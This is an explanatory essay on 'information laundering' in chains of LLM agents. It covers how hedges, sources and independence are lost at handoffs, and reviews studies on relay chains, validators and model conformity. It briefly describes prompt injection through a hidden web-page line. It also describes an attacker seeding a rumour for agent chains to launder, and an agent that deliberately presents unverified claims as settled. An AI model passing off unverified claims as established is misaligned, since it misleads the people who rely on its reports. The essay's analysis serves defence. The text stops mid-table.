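# Information laundering across chains of communicating AI agents, and what hearsay law suggests about it

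## What is information laundering between AI agents?

Information laundering between AI agents occurs when a claim comes to seem more credible as agents pass it along, even though no new evidence supports it. One person's guess can reach the last reader as an established fact without anyone having checked it. The term comes from research on propaganda and the media, where it describes how a rumour gains respectability by moving through newspapers, blogs and websites. The law of evidence has dealt with a related problem for centuries through the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current hearing that a party offers to prove that what it says is true.

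### Agents, handoffs and chains

An agent is a language model set up to carry out a task, often with tools such as a search engine or a database, and to pass on its results. Developers often divide a large job among several agents, so that one collects documents, another analyses them and another drafts the report. The agents can all use the same model. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) built chains of five agents, each a separate call to a language model. Each call read the text from the previous stage, wrote a summary for the next, and kept no memory of the exchange. In some runs, all five agents used the same model.

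A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. The chain is the sequence of agents and tools a claim passes through from its origin to its final reader, and it can fork and rejoin. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a handoff from ordinary communication because the receiving agent takes over responsibility for the next step and uses what it has received as a premise or runs it as a command.

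When one agent hands work to another, it usually passes on a rewritten summary, because a model can take in only so much text at once, every extra page takes time and costs money, and the next agent needs something short enough to act on. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a planner proposes an action, a summariser compresses the message, a memory component stores a still shorter version, and a safety monitor approves or refuses the action based on what remains. The monitor cannot see the original evidence or the edits made to it.

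Even a careful summary loses some of an agent's uncertainty because of the form that agents' outputs take. An agent may pass on the same single answer whether its model gave nearly equal weight to two answers or almost all its weight to one, so the recipient can't tell the two cases apart. Shi and colleagues call this a many-to-one projection, because different states of doubt produce the same search query, filled-in field or sentence. A fixed format can also hide uncertainty. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) evaluates a system whose agents interview a person, extract the content and then answer a recipient's questions about it. The format for the extracted content did not properly separate stated facts from inferences and uncertain claims, and the answers presented all of them with equal confidence.

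### The factory that might close

Suppose a trade newsletter prints one sentence about a factory, and a manufacturer that buys parts from the factory has six agents watching its supply chain. The claim could travel like this:

| Step | Text that goes forward |
|---|---|
| Newsletter | A supplier who asked not to be named thinks the factory might close in March. |
| Extractor | Event: possible factory closure. Date: March. Source: trade newsletter. |
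| Analyst | Trade press points to a likely closure of the factory in March. |
| Summariser | The factory will close in March. |
| Writer of the supply-risk report | The factory will close in March. |
| Writer of the regional report | The factory will close in March. |
| Editor | Two reports confirm that the factory will close in March. |

Each step here is plausible. The extractor fills in a form that has a field for the source but none for the source's own doubts, so it records the newsletter and leaves out the supplier. The analyst, working only from that record, turns "possible" into "likely" and one newsletter into "trade press". The summariser has an instruction to be brief, and qualifiers are easy to cut. Both report writers then faithfully copy the summary word for word. The editor finds the same statement in two separate documents and describes them as one normally would describe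 two documents that agree.

A purchasing manager who reads the last line might start looking for another source of parts that afternoon, even though the only evidence is still one supplier's guess.

"Likely" would have been a fair word if the analyst had found new evidence, such as an official notice of redundancies at the factory. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) similarly holds that a step strengthens a claim only if it adds an observation or an independently validated rule of inference. Rewording the claim or sending it through another model adds neither. Shortening a claim is often harmless. A summary that left out the month or the factory would be less informative, but it wouldn't make the claim look any better founded.

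### Three losses

The example runs together three losses that are worth keeping apart, since a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

By the time the summariser has finished, the text no longer mentions the newsletter or the supplier. The claim has lost its provenance, the record of where it came from and what happened to it on the way. Even an anonymous attribution like "a supplier who asked not to be named" helps a reader judge the claim. Suppliers see orders rise and fall, so this one may have had real grounds for the guess, but it may also have been in a dispute with the factory over an unpaid bill. A reader who has the newsletter's name can at least call its editor. Cao and Dou add that after several rewrites it becomes hard to tell whether a piece of information came from an early agent or a later one, a difficulty that grows with the length of the chain.

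The newsletter's uncertainty is missing from the summariser's version. The original sentence contains two hedges, words that mark a claim as uncertain. "Thinks" presents the closure as one person's opinion, and "might" makes that opinion tentative. Without them, the summary gives no hint of the claim's verification status, meaning whether anyone has checked it, by whom and against what. The newsletter never stated that nobody had checked, but a reader could infer it from "thinks".

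Hu studies a starker version, in which a note says that someone has authorised an action and explicitly labels that claim "unverified". As agents pass the note along, the label may be dropped while the claim remains. Hu also counts the label as lost if it stays in the text but is separated from its claim. This would happen if the supply-risk report ended with a warning that some of its contents were unconfirmed, since the manager could not tell that the warning applied to the factory.

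**The common origin.** Both reports trace back to the same summary, newsletter and supplier, but the editor's line implies independent corroboration, meaning support from sources that do not draw on one another or on a common origin. Journalists and intelligence analysts call this pattern circular reporting. It is the hardest of these losses to spot from inside the chain, because neither report alone gives a false impression of how many sources there are. The problem arises only when the two are combined without noting their common origin.

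Each loss can occur without the others. "According to an unnamed supplier, the factory will close in March" keeps the source but drops the doubt, while "The factory might close in March" drops the source. An editor who wrote "two reports suggest that the factory might close" would have kept the doubt but counted one supplier twice. Losing the source does make double counting harder to catch, though. If both reports had named the newsletter, the editor might have noticed the overlap. If they had instead cited two different internal memos, both based on the newsletter, they would still have looked like two sources.

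### Where the phrase comes from

The communication scholar Adam Klein was using the phrase "information laundering" by 2009, in *A Space for Hate*, a book about white-power websites. According to Garcia's 2011 review of the book, Klein meant the use of credible websites, such as Google and Wikipedia, to funnel people towards racist ones. A journal article on the idea followed in 2012, *Slipping Racism into the Mainstream*, which Pace University's *Adam Klein* page lists with the subtitle *A Theory of Information Laundering*. In *Hate Speech in the Information Age*, Klein (2017) argued that search engines, blogs and social networks can unwittingly turn hate speech into accepted knowledge. Klein's article for The Conversation, *How online hate infiltrates social media and politics*, describes false stories mingling with legitimate information until they are "washed of their radical origins".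 So from early on the theory allowed for intermediaries that spread hate groups' material without bad intentions.

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, later turned the metaphor into a method for tracing Russian influence campaigns. *Information Laundering in the Nordic-Baltic Region* (Carrasco Rodríguez, 2020) applied the method to 32 cases in eight countries, using three phases taken from money laundering. In placement, someone first distorts a piece of information. In layering, a network of intermediaries distorts and spreads it further. In integration, legitimate media or social media users accept the result. The definition fits the factory example badly because it involves hostile actors and false or deceitful information. The details fit better, since the first distortion may be accidental and some participants are "accidental actors" who do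 not know they are taking part.

When the two report writers copied the summary, they produced what Carrasco Rodríguez calls source magnification, an increase in the number of sources carrying a story, which adds to its impact whatever its quality. The study separates this from laundering because sharing a story unchanged distorts nothing. That separation is hard to maintain for agents, because the editor could not have written "confirm" without the two copies, even though they altered no words.

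A broader reading of the term suits agents better. In *Information Laundering and Globalized Media*, Arjomand criticises Klein for tying the idea to the internet, and extends it beyond coordinated disinformation to include lazy journalism that lightly rewrites press releases. In one of Arjomand's examples, from December 1972, three leading Indian newspapers all reproduced the same story from a Kuwaiti paper, which claimed that the CIA had plotted to assassinate Indira Gandhi. The story was Soviet propaganda, and communist members of parliament used it to demand an official investigation.

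Arjomand also defines information as "dirty" to the degree that readers would interpret it differently if they could see where it came from, even if it is true. We can test the factory claim by showing the purchasing manager the newsletter's sentence beside the editor's and seeing whether the manager still wants to change suppliers.

Several variants of the phrase appeared in research on AI agents in 2026. Romanchuk and Bondar described "semantic laundering", in which a weakly supported statement is treated as an observation because it has passed through a trusted interface, such as a tool. Their argument about how developers build these systems is theoretical and includes no measurements. Shi and colleagues used "confidence laundering" for shaky decisions that seem reliable because they arrive looking finished, and Hu used "verification-status laundering" for the loss of a claim's verification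 label. The last two terms are mainly about lost uncertainty. The false impression of a second source gets less attention, though Romanchuk and Bondar come close to it when they discuss a model that "validates" another's claim without consulting anything new.

### Hallucination, prompt injection and honest mistakes

Hallucination, a better-known failure of language models, resembles laundering but involves inventing content. If the analyst had added that 400 workers would lose their jobs, with no such figure in its input, that would be a hallucination. The closure was not invented, since a real supplier had considered the possibility. The distinction is not always clear, though. Cao and Dou define hallucination as content that a model generates without reliable supporting evidence, so "the factory will close" might also count. In practice, hallucinations also get laundered when one agent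 invents a figure and later agents make it look well sourced.

The difference matters most for detection. A check for invented content compares an output with its source material. Such a check might well catch the analyst's "likely" and the summariser's "will" if it were run at every handoff. But it would not flag the two copies, and it could also pass the editor's line, because two reports do contain the statement.

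Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a hidden line on a web page telling it to recommend a certain product, so that the agent follows the planted text instead of its user. Laundering requires no such text, so a filter that searched the factory chain for malicious instructions would find none. Hu points out that most security research on chains of agents looks at what someone has inserted, whereas the harm in laundering comes from information lost in an ordinary handoff.

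The six agents produced their result without anyone intending to deceive, but an attacker could exploit the same process. Somebody who wanted to hurt the factory's owner could feed the newsletter a rumour and let the manufacturer's agents launder it. Hu also allows for a component early in the chain that deliberately presents an unverified claim as settled.

A laundered claim can be true, and its source material can be accurate. In a companion study of Germany, NATO StratCom COE found Kremlin-aligned outlets taking accurate reports from the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* and distorting them. The supplier may also have guessed right. Romanchuk and Bondar compare such cases to a puzzle that the philosopher Edmund Gettier published in 1963, about people who hold a true belief on reasonable-looking grounds that have no proper connection to what makes it true. If the factory does shut in March,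 the editor's prediction will be right, but the statement that two reports had confirmed it will be just as misleading as before.

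## What is lost when agents relay a claim?

The factory chain is invented, but researchers who run real chains find many of the same losses. Hedges, quotations and dissenting views disappear quickly. Unlike in the example, however, the wording tends to settle at a moderate level of confidence instead of strengthening to "will".

### The telephone game

These experiments borrow a design that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932. The first participant receives a text and writes a version for the next, who sees only that version and writes another, as in the children's game of telephone.

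Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, replaced the people with language models. They started from 20 human-written texts and ran chains of 50 steps, with instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At each step they measured its length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity. They wanted to know whether texts that start out different drift towards a common form, which they call an attractor. To find one, they fitted a straight line to the results:

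*final value = I + s × initial value*

Here *I* is a constant and *s* is the share of an initial difference that survives. If *s* is close to 1, a text that begins more positive than another stays more positive by about the same amount, and if *s* is close to 0, the end of the chain hardly depends on the beginning. Perez and colleagues found that open-ended instructions pulled texts towards an attractor more strongly than tight ones did, and that the first step was often a poor guide to where a text would end up.

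A text can keep its length and tone and still get the facts wrong. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether facts survived when small models translated English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. The number 50,000 survived repeated translation through Thai, but almost everything it referred to changed. After ten round trips, a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and after 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation.

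Translating through French did much less damage than translating through Thai, and the models also lost facts when they rephrased English text without translating it. In follow-up tests on 30 documents, Mohamed and colleagues preserved more facts by giving tighter instructions or by lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. At the lowest temperature, fact preservation fell slightly over the first two round trips and then held steady.

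### What survives a hundred relays

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and a task much closer to an ordinary handoff. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text, as in Cao and Dou's chains, and had a single instruction: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." The researchers ran 100 chains of 100 agents for each starting text. A final call then rewrote the result for a human reader.

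Their first text was a made-up 195-word news article about the city of Riverside, which plans to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. A councilman who voted against the plan warns of cost overruns and points to an earlier parks project that went 40% over budget. The researchers marked 26 details in the article and checked which remained after each relay.

The chains lost about two-thirds of the 26 details within the first 20 relays and then levelled off, with an average of 8.8 surviving. The text shrank to about 50 words but stayed fairly close to the original in overall meaning, with a similarity score of about 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. So the newer model mostly deleted details, whereas the small translation models had garbled them.

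Some types of detail were lost much faster than others. The half-life in the table is the number of relays after which a type of detail has a 50% chance of remaining.

| Type of detail | Example | Still present after 100 relays | Half-life in relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Riverside | 100% | over 100 |
| Organisation | City Council | 50% | over 100 |
| Money and quantities | $4.7 million, three libraries | over 50% | over 100 |
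| Dates | September 2026 | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Vote count | 6–3 | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| People | the councilman's name | 25–50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | "cost overruns" | under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Claims and hedges | "likely to increase" | under 25% | 1 |

A reader at the end of the chain still learns what is happening and where. The missing details are mostly those the reader would need to judge the plan, such as who objected, why, and how sure they were. The final rewrite for a human restored none of these details because the last agent had only the shortened text.

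The result for hedges is weaker than it looks, because it rests on two phrases in one article, "likely to increase", which refers to the budget, and "acknowledged concerns". The second is hardly a hedge, since it describes the mayor admitting something.

Ghafouri and Ferrara take the short half-life as a sign of "certainty inflation", in which a tentative claim loses its qualification and becomes a flat assertion. That may happen, but counting surviving phrases can't establish it, because the article's claims disappeared as fast as its hedges did. The warning about the budget may have been dropped entirely instead of becoming "the budget will increase". In that case the reader never hears of the risk, which is a different failure from hearing of it with false confidence.

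### Whose view was it?

In a separate study, Ghafouri and Ferrara looked at what happens to attributed views, using a neutral text about how organisations should handle personal data. The text presented three positions, each with trade-offs. Unlike the councilman's objection, these positions didn't belong to a particular person and were introduced with phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes" and "some observers suggest".

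After 100 relays, the texts retained an average of 0.91 of the three positions, and only 59% still acknowledged a trade-off. Words typical of analytical schemes, such as "framework" and "pillars", became 74% more common. The original contained no numbered lists or bullet points, but the final versions averaged 1.13. The final texts presented a disagreement between people as a set of factors to consider. They did not become arguments for one side, however. A language model rated the originals 1.04 for advocacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the final versions 1.88.

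The count of surviving positions is rough because it treats a position as present only if at least two of its keywords appear, so it could miss a short paraphrase that keeps the idea. The original text also never named anyone who held these views, so the study shows how easily models drop "some observers suggest" but not how they would treat "the finance director disagrees". The nearest evidence on that is the case of the councilman, who did badly, as the tests with human readers show.

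An argument can also lose more of its content when it shares a text with others. In another study, Ghafouri and Ferrara put four arguments about a policy into one text, two of a kind that people tend to find persuasive and two weaker ones, and measured how many of each argument's key phrases survived. The stronger arguments kept 25% of their key phrases and the weaker ones 14%. An environmental argument for denser housing kept 34% when it was relayed alone but only 14% when it was combined with the others. Arguments for and against each policy survived about equally well.

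The researchers conclude that competition mainly hurts weak arguments, which lost 15 percentage points to it, compared with 3 for strong ones. But there were only eight arguments, so the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). If it is real, caveats would probably suffer from competition too, because they nearly always share a text with a more striking main claim.

Tone can carry information too. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study of emotional social media posts, anxiety was still the main emotion in 96% of the texts at the end of the chain. After the single rewrite for a human reader, the figure was 27%, and most of the rest had turned hopeful. The study tested only one post for each emotion, so the evidence is thin. Still, it suggests that the last agent in a chain can lose information that a hundred earlier agents mostly kept, at least when a worried tone is part of the warning.

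### Firm and tentative claims end up alike

To study certainty directly, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most hedged text describes the link as "speculative" and the evidence as "a tentative observation". The wording gets steadily firmer across the texts, up to "a biological certainty" in the last. Each text went through 100 separate chains, for a total of 1,000. The researchers scored the wording from 0 (no confidence) to 10 (absolute certainty) at the start and after every tenth relay.

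The ten texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on this scale. After 100 relays, they were all near 4.4. The four hedged texts had risen by 0.51 to 1.78 points, and the five assertive ones had fallen by 1.29 to 2.60. The gap between the most assertive and most hedged texts shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60.

A text that scores 4.4 is not very confident. The firmest of the four hedged texts started near that score, with phrases like "studies indicate" and "typically". On this evidence, the supplier's guess about the factory would more likely become "the factory is expected to close in March" than "the factory will close in March".

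In one respect that is worse than inflation, because it is harder for a reader to correct. If every relay chain added two points of confidence, *s* would be 1 and *I* would be 2 in the line that Perez and colleagues fitted. A reader who knew this could subtract two points and recover the original level of confidence. In the sweetener chains, the average gap between the five more tentative texts and the five firmer ones fell from 3.06 points to 0.25, which makes *s* about 0.08. One extra point of confidence at the start led to less than a tenth of a point at the end, and random variation between chains easily hides a difference that small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a final text from the firmer half would outscore one from the more tentative half only about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

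Relaying claims worsens calibration, the match between how confident a text sounds and how good its evidence is. Suppose half the claims reaching the purchasing manager are rumours that come true one time in five, and half are official notices that come true nine times in ten. If the chain gives all of them the same moderate wording, the manager can do no better than treat every claim as 55% likely. That figure is right on average but far too high for a rumour and far too low for a notice, so the manager will change suppliers too readily on rumours and too slowly on notices.

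The experiment doesn't quite prove that this happens. All ten sweetener texts describe the same body of evidence with different levels of confidence, so they can't all be right about how strong it is. A model that knew the research and moved every text towards a sensible level of confidence would improve most of them. Some of the firmer texts also make bigger claims. In one, sweeteners cause weight loss, while in a milder one they support weight management, so a model that tones down the wording may also be correcting the content.

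A better test would relay claims that deserve different levels of confidence and check whether the strongly supported ones are still stated firmly. It should also include claims the model has no way of knowing about. In the factory example, the newsletter's "thinks" and "might" are the agent's only evidence of how certain the claim is, so replacing them with its usual tone can't be a correction.

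### What human readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people for each type of text. Some read an original, and others read a version that had been through 100 relays and the final rewrite.

Readers of the original library article answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Most of the second group still knew how much the city would spend (78%) and what share of residents supported the plan (88%). Almost none knew how many jobs it would create (2%) or which councilman had opposed it (1%). The high score for residents' support is consistent with the rapid loss of percentages in the table, because the article contains four percentages and the average would be low even if the chains usually kept the figure for residents' support and dropped the other three.

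These readers did notice that something was missing. They rated the relayed article as less sufficient in its information, at 2.86 out of 7 compared with 3.49. The sweetener texts produced the opposite reaction. People read one hedged and one assertive text, and they preferred the relayed version of both:

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
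|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trustworthy | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Level of confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would share it | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

This is close to a direct measurement of information laundering. Nobody added evidence between the first version and the last, but readers found the claims more believable in the last. They also thought its level of confidence suited the subject better, so nothing in the wording would have prompted them to check. They were no more likely to plan to use sweeteners, which suggests the effect has a limit.

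Part of the result may be due to readers preferring normal prose, since several of the originals are awkward to read. One hedged text calls sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar", and the most assertive one calls doubt about them "pure delusion". Ghafouri and Ferrara also measured credibility only for the sweetener texts. When they asked about related qualities in other texts, readers rated the relayed versions lower. They thought the relayed text about a controversial campus speaker was much less fair to both sides (4.46, down from 6.46), and they found relayed emotional posts less genuine.

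So relaying seems to add the most persuasiveness to short factual claims whose original wording was either timid or overblown, and it does not make every kind of text more persuasive. Unfortunately, short factual claims are what agents usually pass to each other.

### How much of this is the instruction?

An agent told to share "the important parts" will leave some parts out. When a hundred agents in a row follow that instruction, the text is bound to shrink, and the 34% survival rate partly reflects this. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran no chains with a different instruction, so their results can't show how much would still be lost if the agents were told to keep everything.

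However, the instruction does not explain why the model cut the parts it did. The model was not told that the price of the renovation mattered more than the objection to it, yet it prioritised the price in much the same way across 100 chains. The request for the important parts also included no guidance on confidence. The sweetener texts started at only 55 to 60 words, about the length at which the library article settled, so they had less to lose and their convergence is harder to attribute to summarising.

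*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of research that uses language models to simulate human societies, compares instructions directly, though with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It includes a repeat of a telephone game that Liu and colleagues published in 2025. Each chain relayed a text 15 times. The original instructions were to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". The repeat added a version without those words and another with instructions to be as inaccurate as possible, with 100 chains for each.

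Without the request for accuracy, the messages drifted away from the original significantly faster. The chains with no guidance did not differ significantly from those told to be inaccurate, although the result was near the usual threshold (p = 0.079) and a larger experiment might find a difference. These results suggest that a model does not default to accuracy when its only job is to relay a message.

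*The PIMMUR Principles* treats this as a flaw in the earlier research, since a study that tells its agents to be accurate can't then present their accuracy as a discovery about human societies. The finding is still useful to someone building a chain of agents, who has to write some instructions anyway, because a few words about accuracy appear to slow the drift. It also fits the better results that Mohamed and colleagues got from tighter prompts.

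It is unclear whether such words would preserve a hedge. The repeated telephone game scored each message by its overall similarity to the original, and "the factory might close" is very similar to "the factory will close". In the library chains, similarity was still about 0.78 after most of the marked details had been lost. None of these experiments told agents to preserve uncertainty and then counted the hedges that survived.

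The length of the chains raises a separate doubt, because a chain of 100 would be very unusual, and the factory claim passed through five agents after the newsletter printed it. How much this matters depends on the type of loss. Hedges and claims had a half-life of one relay, so a single summary is enough to lose about half of them. We can't assume from this that an eighth of hedges survive three handoffs, because the losses slowed as the chains went on and there were only those two phrases to count.

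Much less is known about certainty in short chains. Ghafouri and Ferrara scored the sweetener texts at the start and not again until the tenth relay, so the convergence might happen almost at once or gradually. The human readers saw only originals and texts from the end of the chain. No one in these studies tested whether a claim looks more credible after three handoffs, the case that matters most in practice.

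Real chains also vary more than the experimental ones. An extractor, an analyst and an editor have different instructions and may run on different models, and an agent that can still see the source might restore what another left out. But using several models doesn't by itself prevent loss. When Mohamed and colleagues mixed models in a rephrasing chain, the text lost more facts than it did with any one of the models alone.

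### Fewer hallucinations and fewer facts

Some agents receive much more than the last message. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), each agent saw the original question and every earlier answer before it wrote an improved version. The researchers ran 500 of these chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. To give each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, they split it into single claims and compared these with reference facts, with help from a language model as judge.

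In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. This supports passing work between agents and is evidence against the idea that errors must accumulate along a chain. However, factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

An answer's hallucination score can fall while the answer also loses sound claims, because the score is an average over the claims that remain. If each claim is scored as either right or wrong, an answer with six sound claims and four unsupported ones has a hallucination score of 0.4. If the next agent cuts all four unsupported claims and two of the sound ones, the score drops to zero, but the reader has lost two facts.

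Jamshidi and colleagues traced individual claims from one agent to the next. The agents corrected 35.2% of the claims and weakened another 19.4%, making them less risky without fully fixing them. They left 21.3% as unsupported as before and made 7.3% worse. They deleted 11.4% and overcorrected another 3.8%, spoiling or removing something that had been true. Correction was the most common outcome, but some of the improvement came from agents saying less.

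The comparison between first and last agents is flawed because the model changed along with the position. LLaMA's average score over all its answers matches the third agent's score to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's averages match the first agent's. This means that in the main experiment GPT-5.3 always wrote first, and LLaMA always wrote last in the three-agent chains. Some of the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 may have occurred only because LLaMA scores lower than GPT-5.3 on this measure.

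A smaller comparison in the same work, which varies the order of the models, helps to separate the two. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, its hallucination score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two models. It scored about 0.42 when it wrote first, so seeing earlier answers seems to help. Its accuracy was about 0.79 in either position, so the loss of accuracy in the main experiment may have more to do with LLaMA's tendencies than with the number of agents.

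To someone watching a chain from outside, a falling hallucination score looks like progress either way. The score also doesn't measure attribution. An answer that replaced "one supplier thinks" with a plain statement would score no worse, as long as the statement agreed with the reference facts.

These agents also had an advantage that many others lack, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about subjects like photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. A later agent can therefore often correct a mistake about them. Even so, the average hallucination score ranged from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes. An agent relaying a newsletter's sentence about a factory has no such training to help it. Unless it goes back to the source or finds new evidence, it can repeat the claim, soften it or leave it out, but it cannot correct it.

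## Why does a receiving agent treat a relayed claim as established?

An agent that receives "The factory will close in March" has to decide how much weight to give it. The software connecting the agents first labels the sentence as a message, an instruction or a tool result, and the model then weighs it against the other information it has. Both steps tend to favour accepting the claim.

### How a guess becomes an observation

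Romanchuk and Bondar's account of semantic laundering is about the software. (*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) uses the same phrase for something else, the loss of security labels when a model rewrites confidential text.) They start from warrant, a philosophical term for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, and define it as a pair:

*warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩*

Here *O* is the set of observations behind a claim *P*, and *I* is the set of inference rules that lead from *O* to *P*. The warrant for *P* therefore grows only with a new observation or a validated rule, such as a verified algorithm.

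By their definition, a system launders a claim when four conditions hold:

1. The claim starts with weak warrant.
2. It passes through a boundary, such as a tool call or another model.
3. It comes out with strong warrant.
4. Nothing in between added an observation or a validated rule.

The conditions contradict each other if read literally, because warrant can't grow when nothing was added. The definition makes sense only if "strong" describes the status the system records for a claim, regardless of the claim's actual support.

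Romanchuk and Bondar then divide tools into three classes:

| Class | What it returns | Examples | Can it supply observations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | The state of something outside the system | Database query, sensor | Yes |
| Computation | A fixed transformation of existing observations | Sorting, filtering | Yes |
| Generator | A new claim | Language model | No |

They argue that common agent frameworks ignore these differences, and give the example of a tool named "risk_expert". The tool is described as assessing the risk of a task, but all it does is call a second language model.

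Suppose the analyst in the factory chain had such a tool. The analyst sends it a query about how serious the threat of closure is, and the tool forwards the query to the second model, whose only information about the factory is the extractor's record. The second model returns a guess, "High risk". The software adds this answer to the analyst's record as a tool result, the same label it would put on a stock level from the company's database. When the software then prompts the analyst for a recommendation, the guess looks like a measurement, and the analyst suggests changing suppliers even though no one has looked at the factory.

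Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested whether models respond to such a label. They measured how far an answer from outside displaces the one a model already favours. For example, a calculator might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. They describe the result with an equation for the odds between two answers:

*final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + push from the new evidence*

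A model that followed Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, would have *w* = 1, meaning it would keep its initial view in full and add the new evidence to it. In arithmetic tests on nine models, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65. At 0.4, a model that began by favouring 127 over 137 by nine to one would retain odds of only about 2.4 to one before taking the calculator's report into account. The label also affected *w*, which was lower when the number came from a tool than when a user stated the same number.

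### The self-licensing theorem

Romanchuk and Bondar's main result is a theorem of "inevitable self-licensing". It makes three assumptions about a system:

- It treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable claims of a single type.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
- It decides whether to assert each claim outright, assert it conditionally or refuse it, and text written by a model may influence that decision.

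In Romanchuk and Bondar's proof, an agent makes a claim, and a tool passes it to a second model, which returns a comment. The system records the comment as an observation and uses it to help decide the status of the original claim, so one model-written claim helps to certify another. They conclude that circular justification is unavoidable in such a system, and that a better model would not remove it.

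The conclusion is not far from the assumptions, since a system that files opinions as observations can base some of its conclusions on those opinions. "Inevitable" is also too strong, because the assumptions are only that model-written text *may* influence a claim's status. The theorem shows that the design permits circular support, but not how often a decision depends on that support or how often such a decision is wrong. A system could meet all three assumptions and still be right every time. Romanchuk and Bondar accept much of this, and say the theorem doesn't apply to a system that separates the tool classes.

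Two claims of the same type are not necessarily circular. If two engineers inspect a bridge separately, both reports are engineers' opinions, but the second adds evidence because its author looked at the bridge. The tool's comment in the proof is circular because the second model had only the first model's claim to work from.

The proposed remedy is to keep the output of generators out of the observations, but a guess can still enter through a legitimate observer. A database query counts as an observer, even though the database may contain a summary that another agent wrote an hour earlier. Similarly, a search tool that finds the newsletter establishes only that the sentence is on the page, and nothing about the factory.

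The remedy may also be too strict. Romanchuk and Bondar hold that even an ideal language model produces only claims, never observations. But if 95 of a model's last 100 risk assessments proved correct, that record is itself an observation and a reason to take the next assessment seriously. Their rule suits an auditor who must trace every decision back to data, as with the medical devices they discuss, but a purchasing manager who needs the best available estimate would lose useful evidence by following it.

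### When a second model checks the first

Developers often add a validator, an agent that reviews another agent's work. In Romanchuk and Bondar's example, an analyst recommends prioritizing a task, the validator replies that the analysis is correct, and the system marks the claim as validated. The validator consulted nothing, so by their definition the claim is no better supported than before.

By the same definition, a check adds evidence when it contributes an observation, such as an official notice of redundancies at the factory, or applies a sound rule, for example by running a program's tests or a proof checker. A validator that reads the newsletter's original sentence can discover that "likely" has no basis, but this only returns the claim to its original strength.

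A validator can catch a mistake by rereading a claim, even with no new material. The value of its approval depends on how much more often it approves true claims than false ones. If it approves 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, its approval is very weak evidence that a claim is true.

Some evidence suggests that many validators are closer to this than developers would like. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Devharsh Trivedi in which language models reviewed a forensic examiner's reading of file timestamps. The reading relied on an unsupported premise about how Windows 10 records when someone last opened a file. The models had enough knowledge to object, but most confirmed the reading. In their own experiments, Becker and colleagues added a verifier that listed unsupported claims before a group of agents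 voted. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers and never raised accuracy. Becker and colleagues think the verifier came too late, because the agents had already stated their solutions.

A reviewer with access to the original material can also miss an unsupported claim. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed of true fragments that together suggested a rumour. They accepted the rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge who could see the original material reviewed their reports. Confirming each fragment would not have exposed the problem, because the unverified part was the connection between them.

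A validator may also be prone to the same errors as the first agent. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that models from the same provider tend to make the same errors, as do more capable models, even when their architectures differ. Kawada and Kellis found that a model is most easily persuaded by a wrong answer it was already inclined to give. A second copy of the same model is therefore poorly suited to catching the first copy's typical mistakes.

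A model can recognize that an answer is wrong and still use it. In separate trials, Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge a proposed answer and to solve the problem with that answer in view. On logic problems, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid answers that they had correctly rejected as judges. A developer would probably do better to let a failed check block the claim than to rely on the next model not to use a claim it can recognize as wrong.

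### An assertion needs no speaker

Researchers often describe a model that gives in to its peers as conforming, as people do under social pressure. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested whether this effect requires peers. Six small open models answered questions from seven datasets, then answered them again after seeing a block of added text. In the main conditions, the text was six lines that all gave the same wrong answer, usually the wrong option the model had found most plausible.

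| Text between the two answers | Correct answers that the models abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
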